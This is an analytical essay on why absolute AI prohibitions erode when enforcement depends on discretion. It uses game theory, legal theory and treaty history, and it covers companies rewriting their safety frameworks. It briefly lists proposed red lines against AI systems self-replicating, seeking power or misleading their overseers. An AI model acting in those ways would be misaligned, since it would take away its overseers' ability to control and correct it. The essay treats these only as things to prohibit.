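# Why absolute AI prohibitions weaken when enforcement is left to discretion

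## What an absolute prohibition is and what it takes to enforce one

An absolute prohibition forbids an act however useful it would be in a given case. States have long used such prohibitions for conduct they consider intolerable. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, ban whole classes of weapon. Governments and companies have recently begun to write them for artificial intelligence. The European Union has outlawed some uses of AI, several AI companies have promised to hold back models with certain dangerous abilities until adequate safeguards exist, and scientists and former politicians have campaigned for international "red lines".

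An absolute prohibition usually becomes hard to enforce some time after it is announced. Suppose a company promises never to release a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, unless safeguards reliably stop users from getting that help. Two years later, its newest model does well on imperfect tests for this ability. The safeguards are months away, and a competitor has just released a similar model. Someone at the company or in a government now has to decide whether the promise applies and whether to act on it, when the company has the most to lose by keeping it. A state that suspects a treaty partner of cheating faces much the same problem if it needs that partner's help on something else.

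Many prohibitions decay, meaning that they lose force over time because officials stop enforcing them, courts or companies narrow or redefine them, or legislators repeal them. One explanation is discretion, the power of a person or body to choose whether to look for a breach, declare one, or impose the consequence. If that is right, prohibitions should last longer when consequences follow automatically. History could refute this hypothesis. A prohibition that held for decades even though nobody had to punish a breach would count against it, as would an automatic penalty that legislators dismantled the first time it hurt.

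### Bright lines, standards and conditional commitments

A bright-line prohibition bans a defined act or state of affairs, whatever the costs and benefits in a particular case. A standard, such as "take reasonable care", leaves what it requires to be decided in each case. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, illustrated the difference with a police officer. An officer who may ticket all drivers above 55 miles per hour and no others only has to find out how fast each car is going, while one instructed to "ensure safe driving" has to decide what safe driving is.

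On Schauer's account, officials make something a rule by treating it as entrenched. Every rule generalizes from a purpose that it fits imperfectly. A minimum driving age of sixteen, meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, is over-inclusive because it stops some responsible fifteen-year-olds and under-inclusive because it lets some reckless adults drive. Officials entrench a rule when they follow it even where it doesn't serve its purpose; if they follow the purpose instead, they are using it as a rule of thumb. Schauer therefore argued that a body with authority to set a rule aside whenever the rule's purpose seems to require this is not under a rule at all. By that test, a company that declares an absolute prohibition but reserves the right to reconsider whether it still makes sense has adopted a standard rather than a rule.

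Much AI policy uses a conditional commitment instead. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays if they are not. In his main example, X is the ability to give a malicious person advice that creates a substantial chance of their producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer may deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. It may store the model only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor store the model.

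A conditional commitment contains a bright-line prohibition, but the prohibition takes effect only after someone has judged that the model has the dangerous ability and that the safeguards fall short. The evidence on ability is indirect because nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would have novices try to make a real weapon with the model's help. Evaluators mostly use easier proxy tasks instead. Karnofsky suggested leaving a buffer by requiring safeguards once tests show that the model is close to having the ability.

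### What bright lines buy and what they cost

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow compares rules and standards by their costs and by when their content is decided. Rules usually cost more to write because the lawmaker has to settle their content in advance. Standards cost more to use because people have to guess how an official will judge their conduct, and the official has to work out an answer each time. People are also more likely to act on a rule when they can cheaply find out what it requires than on a standard whose content is decided after they act.

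Lawmakers draft a law once, but everyone else has to interpret it again and again, which suggests that rules are most worthwhile for conduct that recurs often, like driving. That argument does not fit a company approaching a dangerous capability for the first time. A better reason for a bright line there is that a court that works out what reasonable care would have been only after a catastrophe is too late to prevent it. But delay can also be informative. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* describes a regulator who sets the requirement after firms have made their first moves, and who can learn from those moves what compliance costs them. The firms that guessed wrong then have to pay to adjust.

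Schauer defends rules with an argument about error and an argument about power. Officials who may depart from a rule whenever it looks foolish will sometimes misjudge what is foolish. If following the rule strictly produces six mistakes in a thousand and allowing discretion produces ten, it can be sensible to follow the rule, even if the six are embarrassing. For his argument about power, Schauer uses the US Constitution, which sets a minimum age of thirty for senators. Even if Congress were right that thirty-five would now serve the purpose better, most people would object that the decision does not belong to Congress. The argument about power is probably the stronger one for AI, because the people who know most about a new model usually work for the company that gains by releasing it.

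Enforcing an absolute prohibition sometimes means punishing a person who broke it for good reasons. Schauer considered penalizing every breach, including those that turned out well, but thought this likely to be "both effective and unworkable", because officials find it psychologically hard to punish a decision that was for the best. He proposed instead that a breach that proves justified should go unpunished and one that does not should be punished very severely, so that only somebody close to certain of being justified would take the risk.

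Larry Alexander (1991) objected in *The Gap* that the scheme might encourage too many breaches by people who wrongly believed themselves justified, and that officials would also recoil from heavy penalties for honest mistakes. He argued that there is always a possible gap between what a person has most reason to do and what a good rule has to demand. One of the few ways he listed of coping with it was to make punishment "more automatic", and so less subject to the instinct to hold back.

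### Five links of enforcement

Punishment is one stage of several. Somebody has to observe the conduct, determine that it is a breach, impose the consequence, lift the consequence when the time comes, and occasionally amend the rule. These are the five links of enforcement, and a few terms go with them:

- **Verification** is the gathering of evidence on compliance by someone other than the party bound.
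- A **determination** is the official finding that someone has crossed the line.
- A **remedy** is what a court or other body gives a person whose right someone has violated, or imposes on the violator.
- An **automatic consequence** is a penalty or restriction that follows a determination unless someone takes a positive step to stop it. The defined event or measurement that sets it off is the **trigger**.
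- An **escape clause** lets a party suspend its commitment under stated conditions.

Discretion can sit at any of the five links. Schauer's officer can't change the speed limit or excuse a speeding driver, but she chooses which streets to patrol, and drivers can speed without being fined on a street she never visits. A town could replace her with a roadside camera that measures speed and sends out fines, but that would only move the choices elsewhere.

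| Link | Officer on patrol | Roadside camera |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | She chooses the streets and the hours | The town chooses the site; the camera then records every car |
| Determining | She compares the measured speed with the limit | The device does the same, within a tolerance that an official chose |
| Imposing | She writes the ticket | The system posts the fine unless someone intervenes |
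| Lifting | A court can cancel the ticket | A court can cancel the fine |
| Amending | The council can raise the limit | The council can raise the limit |

How automatic enforcement is therefore depends on which steps somebody has fixed in advance. If the police chief decides when to switch the speed camera on, the chief can excuse every driver by leaving it off, without waiving any fines. If the council raises the speed limit whenever fines become unpopular, the prohibition can disappear even though the camera works perfectly.

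The effect of an official's inaction also depends on how a prohibition is enforced. Where penalties are discretionary, an official who delays or is too timid to act lets the breach stand. Under prior approval, an act stays forbidden until a named body permits it, so the same delay or timidity leaves the ban in place, even though the official has discretion there too.

### Three kinds of AI prohibition

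Some AI prohibitions are statutory bans. Public bans on dangerous products are common, and Tech Policy Press' *The AI Red Line Challenge* gives the examples of lawn darts, which a US safety agency banned in 1988 after a few deaths, and powdered medical gloves. The leading AI example is Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which prohibits certain practices and relies on public authorities to pursue breaches. Under a statute like this, a firm at least doesn't write the rule that binds it or have the final say on whether it broke that rule.

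Companies have written prohibitions for themselves in safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). These published policies state which capabilities call for which safeguards. They typically set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires action. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' frameworks as of December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine stated conditions for halting deployment, eight stated conditions for halting development, and all twelve provided for their own revision. Unless outsiders intervene, the company runs the tests, interprets them, orders the halt, ends it and rewrites the policy, and it also bears the cost of any halt. California has intervened to some extent through Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish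 a framework and comply with it.

International red lines are mostly still proposals. In March 2024 a group of scientists meeting in Beijing, at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), agreed on five. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
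- take actions to unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand how likely or able it is to cross the other lines.

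The requirement of explicit human approval is fairly close to a bright line, but somebody would have to decide case by case what "unduly" and "substantially" mean.

To enforce the prohibitions, the scientists wanted governments to register the largest models and training runs, and to make access to global markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports that a follow-up meeting in Venice that September, whose participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, concentrated on enforcement mechanisms. The resulting statement, which appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, would have developers demonstrate to domestic authorities that their systems will not cross the lines. This comes close to prior approval if the authorities can refuse permission.

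In September 2025, two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly. It now has more than 300 prominent signatories, who ask governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organizers define a red line as a prohibition on uses or behaviors too dangerous to permit under any circumstances, which makes it a bright line.

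Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* pointed out that the Call commits its signatories to no particular list of red lines, though the organizers offer examples such as a ban on handing nuclear launch authority to AI. Specific prohibitions will be hard to draft. The World Economic Forum (2025) noted that even "advising on weapons of mass destruction" is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on what the user already knows and intends. The organizers envision enforcement through a treaty, national regulators with power to license and penalize, and an independent verification body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It is still undecided whether anyone would have to act on that body's findings.

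Governments do not look likely to meet the deadline. At the General Assembly in September 2026, President Trump said the United States totally opposed what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). On November 24, about five weeks before the Call's deadline, the UN's leader was asking nations to establish safeguards within another year, according to the headline of Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

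### The complaint that unenforced lines do harm

In *Smokey, This Is Not 'Nam*, the AI policy researcher David Manheim (2026) responded to the Call's timetable by asking "which red lines will be left to enforce?" by the end of 2026. For example, people once proposed that AI agents should not act online without intensive supervision. Companies now sell agents that browse and run code, and users can switch off the approval prompts. Manheim saw the same sequence with self-replication and help for weapons makers, where the capability arrives first and people argue about definitions after deployment.

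Manheim went further in the discussion below the post, writing that red lines are great "if, and only if, they have force behind them" and that every line people draw and then ignore makes the next one less useful. He worried that even a deadly chemical attack carried out with AI help would be treated as just one more crossed line. Karl von Wendt, whose earlier list of red lines Manheim had cited, replied that a murder does not make criminal law unnecessary, and that ignoring or redrawing a line is itself a signal. The analogy arguably supports Manheim's point, since police and courts enforce criminal law, and von Wendt agreed that the lines most needed enforcement.

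However, Manheim's examples support a weaker conclusion than he draws. Several of his lines were suggestions from outsiders that no company or state had adopted, so crossing them does not show that a prohibition in force eroded. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* has the same problem, because it proposes that developers act as if they had promised in 2020 to pause at the first signs of deceptive AI, though they had made no such promise. Manheim gives a plausible argument that an ignored line is worse than no line, but no measurements to support it.

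Companies did adopt a threshold for helping novices with biological weapons, but Manheim himself observes that no clean public measurement shows when a model crossed it. Determining that a threshold has been crossed comes before any decision about a penalty, so even an automatic penalty would have had no trigger.

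## Why a threat left to discretion loses credibility

After an official finds that somebody has crossed a line, someone still has to decide whether to punish them, unless the penalty is automatic. The argument that prohibitions decay when officials make this choice freely has four premises:

1. The gain from crossing the line grows over time.
2. Punishing a breach costs the enforcer something too.
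3. An enforcer who is free to choose weighs that cost against the value of a reputation for punishing breaches.
4. The party under the prohibition can foresee what the enforcer will choose.

If all four are true, the gain eventually becomes so large that the enforcer would rather overlook a breach than punish it. The other party expects this and crosses the line. Nobody has to be corrupt or careless for this to happen. A government might sincerely intend to ban any model with a certain dangerous ability, then find that its own armed forces want to use the first one that appears.

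The premises do not hold everywhere. A driver gains about as much from speeding today as he did thirty years ago, and a town makes money by fining him. The premises apply much better to a company that polices itself, because the more its newest model is worth, the more the company loses by holding it back.

### Threats that hurt the person who makes them

A threat is credible only if the person making it will still have reason to carry it out when the time comes. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) pointed out that someone who threatens to fight back if attacked is only telling an opponent what they would do anyway. But people also threaten things they would rather not do, such as calling a strike over a few cents an hour. Once the employer has refused, the strike would cost the union's members more than the few cents are worth, so an employer who knows this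 can ignore the threat.

Schelling's solution was to give up the freedom to back down. He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The seller knows the buyer would go higher and can hold out for more. But suppose the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total. A seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

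Officials can also protect themselves from pressure by giving up the power to reverse a decision. Schelling mentioned police who carry numbered traffic tickets that they cannot erase. An officer who writes down the license number before speaking to the driver cannot withdraw the ticket, so the driver gains nothing by threatening her. At Yale, where Schelling taught, instructors could not change a course grade once they had recorded it.

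However, the seller in Schelling's example could offer the person on the other side of the bet a modest sum to cancel it. The seller would then be negotiating with that person instead of the buyer, and the bet would bind the buyer only to the extent that the person was harder to reach than the buyer or had less reason to give way. Most automatic penalties have the same weakness, because some legislature, board or minister can suspend them.

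Schelling also thought that some commitments are easier to hold to than others. A union can hardly convince anyone that it will never accept less than $2.07½ an hour, because the employer will ask why it would not take a few cents less. Round numbers and principles are easier to hold to, and Schelling's theory of focal points, in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, helps to explain why.

The game theorist Roger Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, illustrates the theory with two people who each decide whether to claim an asset worth 99. If both claim it, they fight and each loses 1. If only one does, that person gets 99 and the other gets nothing. When both expect the first person to claim and the second to defer, neither can do better by acting differently. The same is true with the roles reversed, so the payoffs alone don't determine who gets the asset.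 The two people will settle on the focal point, which is whichever outcome their surroundings or history lead them both to expect, for instance because they share an idea of who owns the asset.

Enforcers often need a focal point as well. Several states might each be willing to impose sanctions only if they expect the others to join. A complete ban gives them an obvious occasion to act together. A threshold of 60 percent on a test of some dangerous ability works less well, because a state that would rather not act can ask why the number isn't 65. After the states have let one breach pass, it is also less obvious where they would act next. Focal points may also help explain why some bans have held without sanctions, since people can keep to a line simply because they expect everyone else to.

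### Good intentions do not solve the problem

Schelling's bargainers are opponents, but the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government can face the same difficulty even when it wants only what is best for its citizens. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a certain flood plain, and the government announces that it will not pay for dams and levees there. People would build elsewhere if they believed this, but they know that once the houses are standing, the government's best choice will be to protect them. So they build on the flood plain, and army engineers then build the levees.

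The government's plan is time-inconsistent, meaning the best plan today includes an action the planner will have good reason to abandon later. The same problem arises with patents, where a government promises inventors a monopoly to encourage invention, but once an invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it.

Kydland and Prescott's main example was inflation. They assumed that

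u = u* + λ(xᵉ − x)

where u is unemployment, u* is its natural rate, x is inflation, xᵉ is the inflation that people expect, and λ is a positive constant. A government can therefore push unemployment below its natural rate only by creating more inflation than people expect. If everyone expects none, a little inflation is tempting. But people understand the temptation, so they expect inflation, and their expectations rise until the government no longer finds a further surprise worthwhile. The country ends up with higher inflation and exactly as much unemployment as it would have had with stable prices. A government with no choice but to keep prices stable would have done better.

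Kydland and Prescott stressed that the officials in their examples are not "stupid or evil" or short-sighted. The officials choose the best action in their situation, but the results are bad because other people have already adjusted to the choice they will make. Kydland and Prescott recommend rules simple enough that everyone can see when an official departs from them, and arrangements that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. For example, Congress could pass economic policy rules that take effect only after two years.

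An AI developer can put a regulator in the same position as a government whose citizens have already built on a flood plain. Once millions of people rely on a model, withdrawing it hurts them, so a regulator who cares about them has a reason to let it stay. The flood-plain example suggests intervening earlier, as a law against building there would. Prior approval does this if the regulator has to decide before anyone relies on the model.

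### A numerical example

Suppose a party gains B by crossing a line. The chance that someone detects the breach is p, the chance that the enforcer punishes it once detected is q, and the penalty is F. The party crosses if

B > p × q × F

Suppose p is 0.8 and F is 100. Suppose also that the enforcer loses B by punishing a breach and values its reputation for punishing breaches at 50. These numbers are invented to show what each element does.

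An enforcer with discretion will punish as long as B is no more than 50. In that range q is 1, so the party expects to lose 80 by crossing the line and does not cross it. When B reaches 51, the enforcer would have to give up 51 to protect something worth 50, so it stops punishing and the expected penalty drops from 80 to zero. The line fails abruptly, even though the nominal penalty is still well above the gain. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would not help, because the enforcer still would not impose it.

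An automatic penalty fixes q at 1, so the prohibition deters violations until B exceeds 80. But if p drops to 0.5, the expected penalty is only 50, and the automatic rule stops deterring violations at the same value of B as the discretionary one.

| Gain from crossing | Discretion, p = 0.8 | Automatic, p = 0.8 | Automatic, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| 60 | Fails | Holds | Fails |
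| 90 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Making the penalty automatic therefore allows the prohibition to hold against larger gains, but only if detection is good enough. Even then, it may not hold for much longer. A gain that rises by 10 a year goes from 50 to 80 in three years, while one that doubles every year does so in about eight months. For the prohibition to hold indefinitely, the penalty has to grow with the gain, B, staying above 1.25 times B when p is 0.8 and above twice B when p is 0.5.

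This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the enforcer loses as much as B by punishing. If it lost only half of B, it would keep punishing until B reached 100. The line would then fail at 80 with or without discretion, and an automatic penalty would add nothing. Discretion does the most damage when the enforcer shares most of the gain from the breach, as a company does when it enforces its own policy. A government shares less of the gain, though perhaps still a good deal if it relies on the company for tax revenue or military technology.

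Fixing q at 1 is also optimistic, because somebody can usually stop an automatic penalty. Suppose the enforcer would lose a further 10 by stopping it, on top of the damage to its reputation, perhaps because it has to win an awkward public vote. It will then stop the penalty whenever B passes 60, and the line fails there. For the line to hold all the way to 80, that further loss would have to be at least 30. The buyer's bet in Schelling's example has the same problem, since it binds the buyer only to the extent that it is hard to cancel.

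In practice, the party under the prohibition has to guess how much the enforcer values its reputation, so breaches would probably become more common gradually. Researchers have used trials of certain punishment to examine whether people respond to certainty as the formula implies.

### Why one tolerated breach can undo a rule

An enforcer's reputation consists of what other people believe, and they may change their minds when they see a breach go unpunished. The example leaves this out by treating reputation as a fixed sum. In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, Bénabou and Tirole (2004) modeled a similar change in beliefs within one person to explain why a private resolution, such as a diet, has any force when nobody else enforces it.

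They answer that people don't know how strong their own will is and can't accurately remember how tempted they felt in the past, so they judge themselves by what they did. A dieter who eats one dessert may conclude that he is the kind of person who gives in, and then see no point in trying.

In the model, a person lives for two periods and has either a strong or a weak will. In each period he can indulge at once or try to resist. If he tries, he soon faces a craving, and either holds out or gives up. A weak-willed person always gives up in the second period, since he has no future to protect. In the first period he may hold out if he values his self-confidence more than relief from the craving. He is more likely to hold out if he starts out confident and if he is likely to remember a lapse. If he remembers one, he doesn't try to resist in the second period.

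Bénabou and Tirole cite some experimental support from Kirby and Guastello, who identified people who preferred a small sum of money immediately to a larger one in six days. The experimenters told them they would face the same choice on four later occasions and could decide freely each time. A third then switched to waiting for the larger sum. Seeing the decision as one of a series evidently helped some people, although most still took the smaller sum.

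The model is about individuals, but it applies fairly naturally to enforcement. Companies and states do not know how determined an enforcer is, so they judge it by how it treats breaches. Suppose the enforcer in the numerical example overlooks a breach when B is 60, and the value of its reputation falls from 50 to 10. If B later drops back to 40, the line no longer holds, although it held at 40 before the enforcer overlooked the breach. The damage outlasts the temptation that caused it, so an enforcer that considers only the current breach will underestimate the harm of letting it pass.

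Tolerating a breach should not weaken an enforcer's credibility if nobody else knows about it, and a good excuse can preserve the enforcer's reputation if other people can check it. Bénabou and Tirole found that when excuses are hard to verify, people may adopt rules that are far too rigid because they fear that any exception will look like weakness. They suggest that this is how some people become misers or workaholics. An enforcer in that position may punish harmless breaches to avoid looking soft. A narrow escape clause might prevent this if outsiders can verify that its conditions have been met.

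One result in the paper complicates the case for automatic penalties. If strict parents force a child to behave well, the child learns nothing about his own willpower and may later lack the confidence to try on his own. Similarly, an enforcer whose penalties have always been automatic never shows that it would choose to punish a breach. If legislators later abolish the mechanism, the enforcer will have no reputation for punishing breaches.

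### When repeated dealings are enough

Discretionary punishment can be credible if the enforcer expects to face similar decisions many times. Schelling observed that an insurance company can threaten to sue over a car accident more convincingly than a private driver, because the company has to think of all its later accidents. Similarly, a state may resist a small attack that isn't worth resisting for its own sake to make its future threats believable.

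A reputation for punishing breaches is worth less to the enforcer when the relationship is shorter. Suppose the reputation brings a benefit of 5 a year. At an interest rate of 10 percent, that benefit is worth 50 today if it lasts forever, which is the figure in the numerical example. If it lasts only five years, it is worth about 19. An official who expects to leave office in five years, and who doesn't care what happens afterwards, would therefore start to tolerate breaches once B passed 19.

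Schelling added that a reputation is a useful pledge only if other people can observe both the commitment and the outcome. Even then, an enforcer who wants to give way can look for a way to reinterpret the commitment so that giving way doesn't count as breaking it. Others then can't easily tell whether the enforcer has changed its mind about the rule or lost its nerve.

The main difficulty for AI is probably how much is at stake in a single case. A regulator that deals with hundreds of small breaches a year has good reason to punish each of them, but it has less reason to punish a breach that is worth more than everything it could protect by being firm.

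### Do parties break their promises on purpose?

The argument so far has assumed that parties violate prohibitions because they benefit from doing so. In *On Compliance*, the legal scholars Chayes and Chayes (1993) disputed this assumption for treaties, arguing that states seldom break them deliberately. In their view, violations happen more often because the treaty is ambiguous, the state lacks the means to comply, or the changes it requires take a long time.

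Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully met their duty to report how much of these chemicals they consumed. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help, so punishing them would not have produced the data.

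Chayes and Chayes recommended managing compliance by clarifying obligations, helping states that struggle, and pressing suspected violators to explain themselves. A state that cannot justify its conduct must eventually choose between complying and openly defying the treaty, which even powerful states find uncomfortable. Because sanctions are expensive and hard to organize, they would reserve them for egregious cases.

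One such case was the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defenses, allowed early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward. This one stood 700 kilometers from the nearest border and pointed across Siberia. The United States complained for years and made progress on later agreements depend on a solution, but it never seriously considered leaving the treaty. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar.

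The treaty survived a flagrant breach, which counts against the idea that one unpunished violation is enough to unravel a rule. But holding up later agreements was itself a kind of penalty. An earlier episode fits the decay argument better. The Soviet Union had already placed radars as far as 400 kilometers from the border, arguably a breach, and the United States did not react. According to Chayes and Chayes, some observers thought this encouraged the Soviet Union to build the Krasnoyarsk radar even further inland, though that is speculation about Soviet motives.

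In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that states mostly comply with their treaties but disputed the conclusion that enforcement matters little. They compared treaties to school orchestras. If a school board cuts rehearsals and its orchestras make no more mistakes than those in the next district, that doesn't show rehearsals are useless, because the orchestras may have switched to easier music. States choose their treaties too, and they may avoid promising anything that would need enforcement.

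Downs and colleagues asked how deep each treaty was, meaning how far it required states to depart from what they would have done anyway. Many arms control agreements were shallow. SALT II, a US-Soviet agreement on nuclear weapons, allowed the number of weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

A model of two countries with tariffs of 100 percent shows why deeper agreements need more enforcement. As the agreed tariff cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In the model, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

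Downs and colleagues also gave examples of breaches that neither unclear rules nor an inability to comply can explain. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, the United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of almost 36,000 tons each, although the limit was 33,000. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), governments repeatedly broke the rules to satisfy domestic industries. When the World Trade Organization replaced that system in the 1990s, governments agreed to lower trade barriers further and also made retaliation closer to automatic. A government that lost a dispute could once block the ruling, but now a ruling stands unless every member agrees to reject it. Downs and colleagues believed that the deeper cuts would have been impossible without the stronger enforcement, though the timing alone can't show that one change depended on the other.

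The most difficult cases for Downs and colleagues are the treaties that ended the Cold War arms race, which required large cuts in nuclear and conventional weapons but had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues replied that the treaties may have been shallower than they look, because the Soviet system was collapsing and its successor might have cut its forces anyway. That may be true, but if any deep treaty that holds can be called shallow afterwards, it is hard to imagine evidence that would count against their argument. States may also enforce a treaty that has no enforcement clause. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai credits Downs and colleagues with showing that states complied with some US-Soviet agreements partly because they expected punishment for any dramatic breach.

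Both sides claim the rules against oil pollution by tankers as a success. For decades governments limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone could check, and tankers routinely exceeded the limit. In 1978 governments required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks instead, and compliance rose to almost 100 percent. Chayes and Chayes emphasize that inspectors could easily see whether a ship had the tanks. Downs and colleagues emphasize that ports could now detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its owner about $20,000 a day. In the numerical example's terms, p and F rose at the same time, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

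Chayes and Chayes show that many breaches have causes that penalties cannot fix. They are less convincing on how common such breaches are, since they concede that nobody can measure the general level of compliance. Downs and colleagues show that a high rate of compliance is weak evidence that enforcement is unnecessary, but not that deep commitments always fail without it. Similarly, an AI company can easily comply with a safety framework that requires little more than it would have done anyway, and its good record would be almost no evidence of whether it would halt a model worth billions of dollars.

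Downs and colleagues also explained why penalties in trade agreements tend to be weak. Political leaders expect to sometimes want to break the rules themselves, for instance to protect an industry before an election, so they set penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat when they need to. A company that writes its own safety framework has much the same incentive.

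## How prohibitions weaken, and how the weakening is measured

A company that writes its own safety framework can get out of a promise by reinterpreting or rewriting it rather than breaking it. Prohibitions therefore weaken in several ways, some much easier for outsiders to see than others.

The simplest way a prohibition weakens is that a breach brings no penalty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish test results, even though its framework had committed it to sharing those results. A California law that allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework took effect only in January 2026.

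A company can also keep the wording of a prohibition but interpret it more narrowly than readers assumed. In January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy barred customers from using its service to "develop or use weapons". The anthropologist Lucy Suchman suggested in The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) that OpenAI could still support military operations under this rule if it defined weapons development narrowly.

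Google DeepMind redefined a threshold in its framework in September 2025. The old version called for action when AI was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" the pace of AI development compared with 2020–2024. The new version refers only to "historical rates" and gives no number. The same revision weakened a promise about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough. The company had said it "will" update them as it learned from testing. It now says it "may" update them if it considers this necessary, so it can leave them unchanged without breaking the promise.

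Finally, a company can repeal a prohibition altogether, as OpenAI and Google have both done with bans on military uses of AI.

### Two repealed bans

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI listed "military and warfare" among its prohibited uses. It then deleted the phrase but kept the ban on weapons. OpenAI wrote in its changelog that it wanted to make the policy clearer, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*. A spokesperson told The Intercept that the company also wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency. The ban may already have been weak, because OpenAI had refused the year before to say whether it would enforce it.

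In 2018, Google promised not to build weapons, or surveillance technology that violated international norms. It made the promise days after confirming that it would not renew a contract to analyze drone footage for the US military. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted at the time that chief executive Sundar Pichai did not specify how anyone would hold the company to its promise. Google also reserved the right to adapt its approach as it learned.

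Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported that Google removed the promise in February 2025. The new text commits Google to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). Google had replaced something close to a bright-line rule with a standard. In Google's *Responsible AI*, two executives cited a better understanding of AI's risks, but also global competition for leadership in AI and their belief that democracies should lead.

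Both companies now work with the US military. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records of the Pentagon's close cooperation with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, which The Intercept obtained by suing. In May 2026 the US Department of War named Google among eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026). Sofia Liguori, an engineer at Google DeepMind, later resigned over its military contracts (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, former researcher Alex Turner recounts that the lab's head, Demis Hassabis, insisted that Google's AI principles "haven't changed". That claim is hard to dispute because the principles now promise only "appropriate" oversight.

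The discretion that mattered was Google's power to amend the promise. An automatic penalty for breaking it would not have preserved it, because Google could remove the promise first. Still, Google left the promise in place for more than six years with nobody outside the company to enforce it. The timing of the repeal fits the idea that prohibitions fail as the gain from violating them grows, but the repeal also came just weeks after a new US president took office, so it's hard to say what caused it.

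### Counting the changes

Reporters are more likely to notice when a company drops a ban on weapons than when it changes a verb on page 12 of a safety framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) set out to count such wording changes and measure how many of them companies disclose.

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Only seven had issued more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from those seven, matching each commitment in the older text to its counterpart in the newer one and noting any additions. This produced 710 commitment instances.

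A commitment could be anything from "must" to "may". Zhu coded each one as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, added, or relocated to another document or a non-binding section. A change was material if it affected at least one of six things:

- what the commitment covers
- what triggers it
- who carries it out
- how strongly it binds
- what the developer discloses
- what consequence follows

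If a commitment became stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu coded it as weakened.

The next step was to ask whether people who read only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. These three weakenings show the possible answers:

| Developer | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | Developer's account | Code |
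|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Do not release a model that reaches the "high" risk threshold | Release it if safeguards reduce the risk enough | States the change | Announced |
| Microsoft | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | Do so at least every twelve months | Mentions "adjusting the update cadence" | Partially announced |
| OpenAI | Continue to enable outside research and government access | Use outside evaluators at the company's discretion | No mention | Silent |

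The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the developer's account does not identify. It has a strict and a lenient form:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

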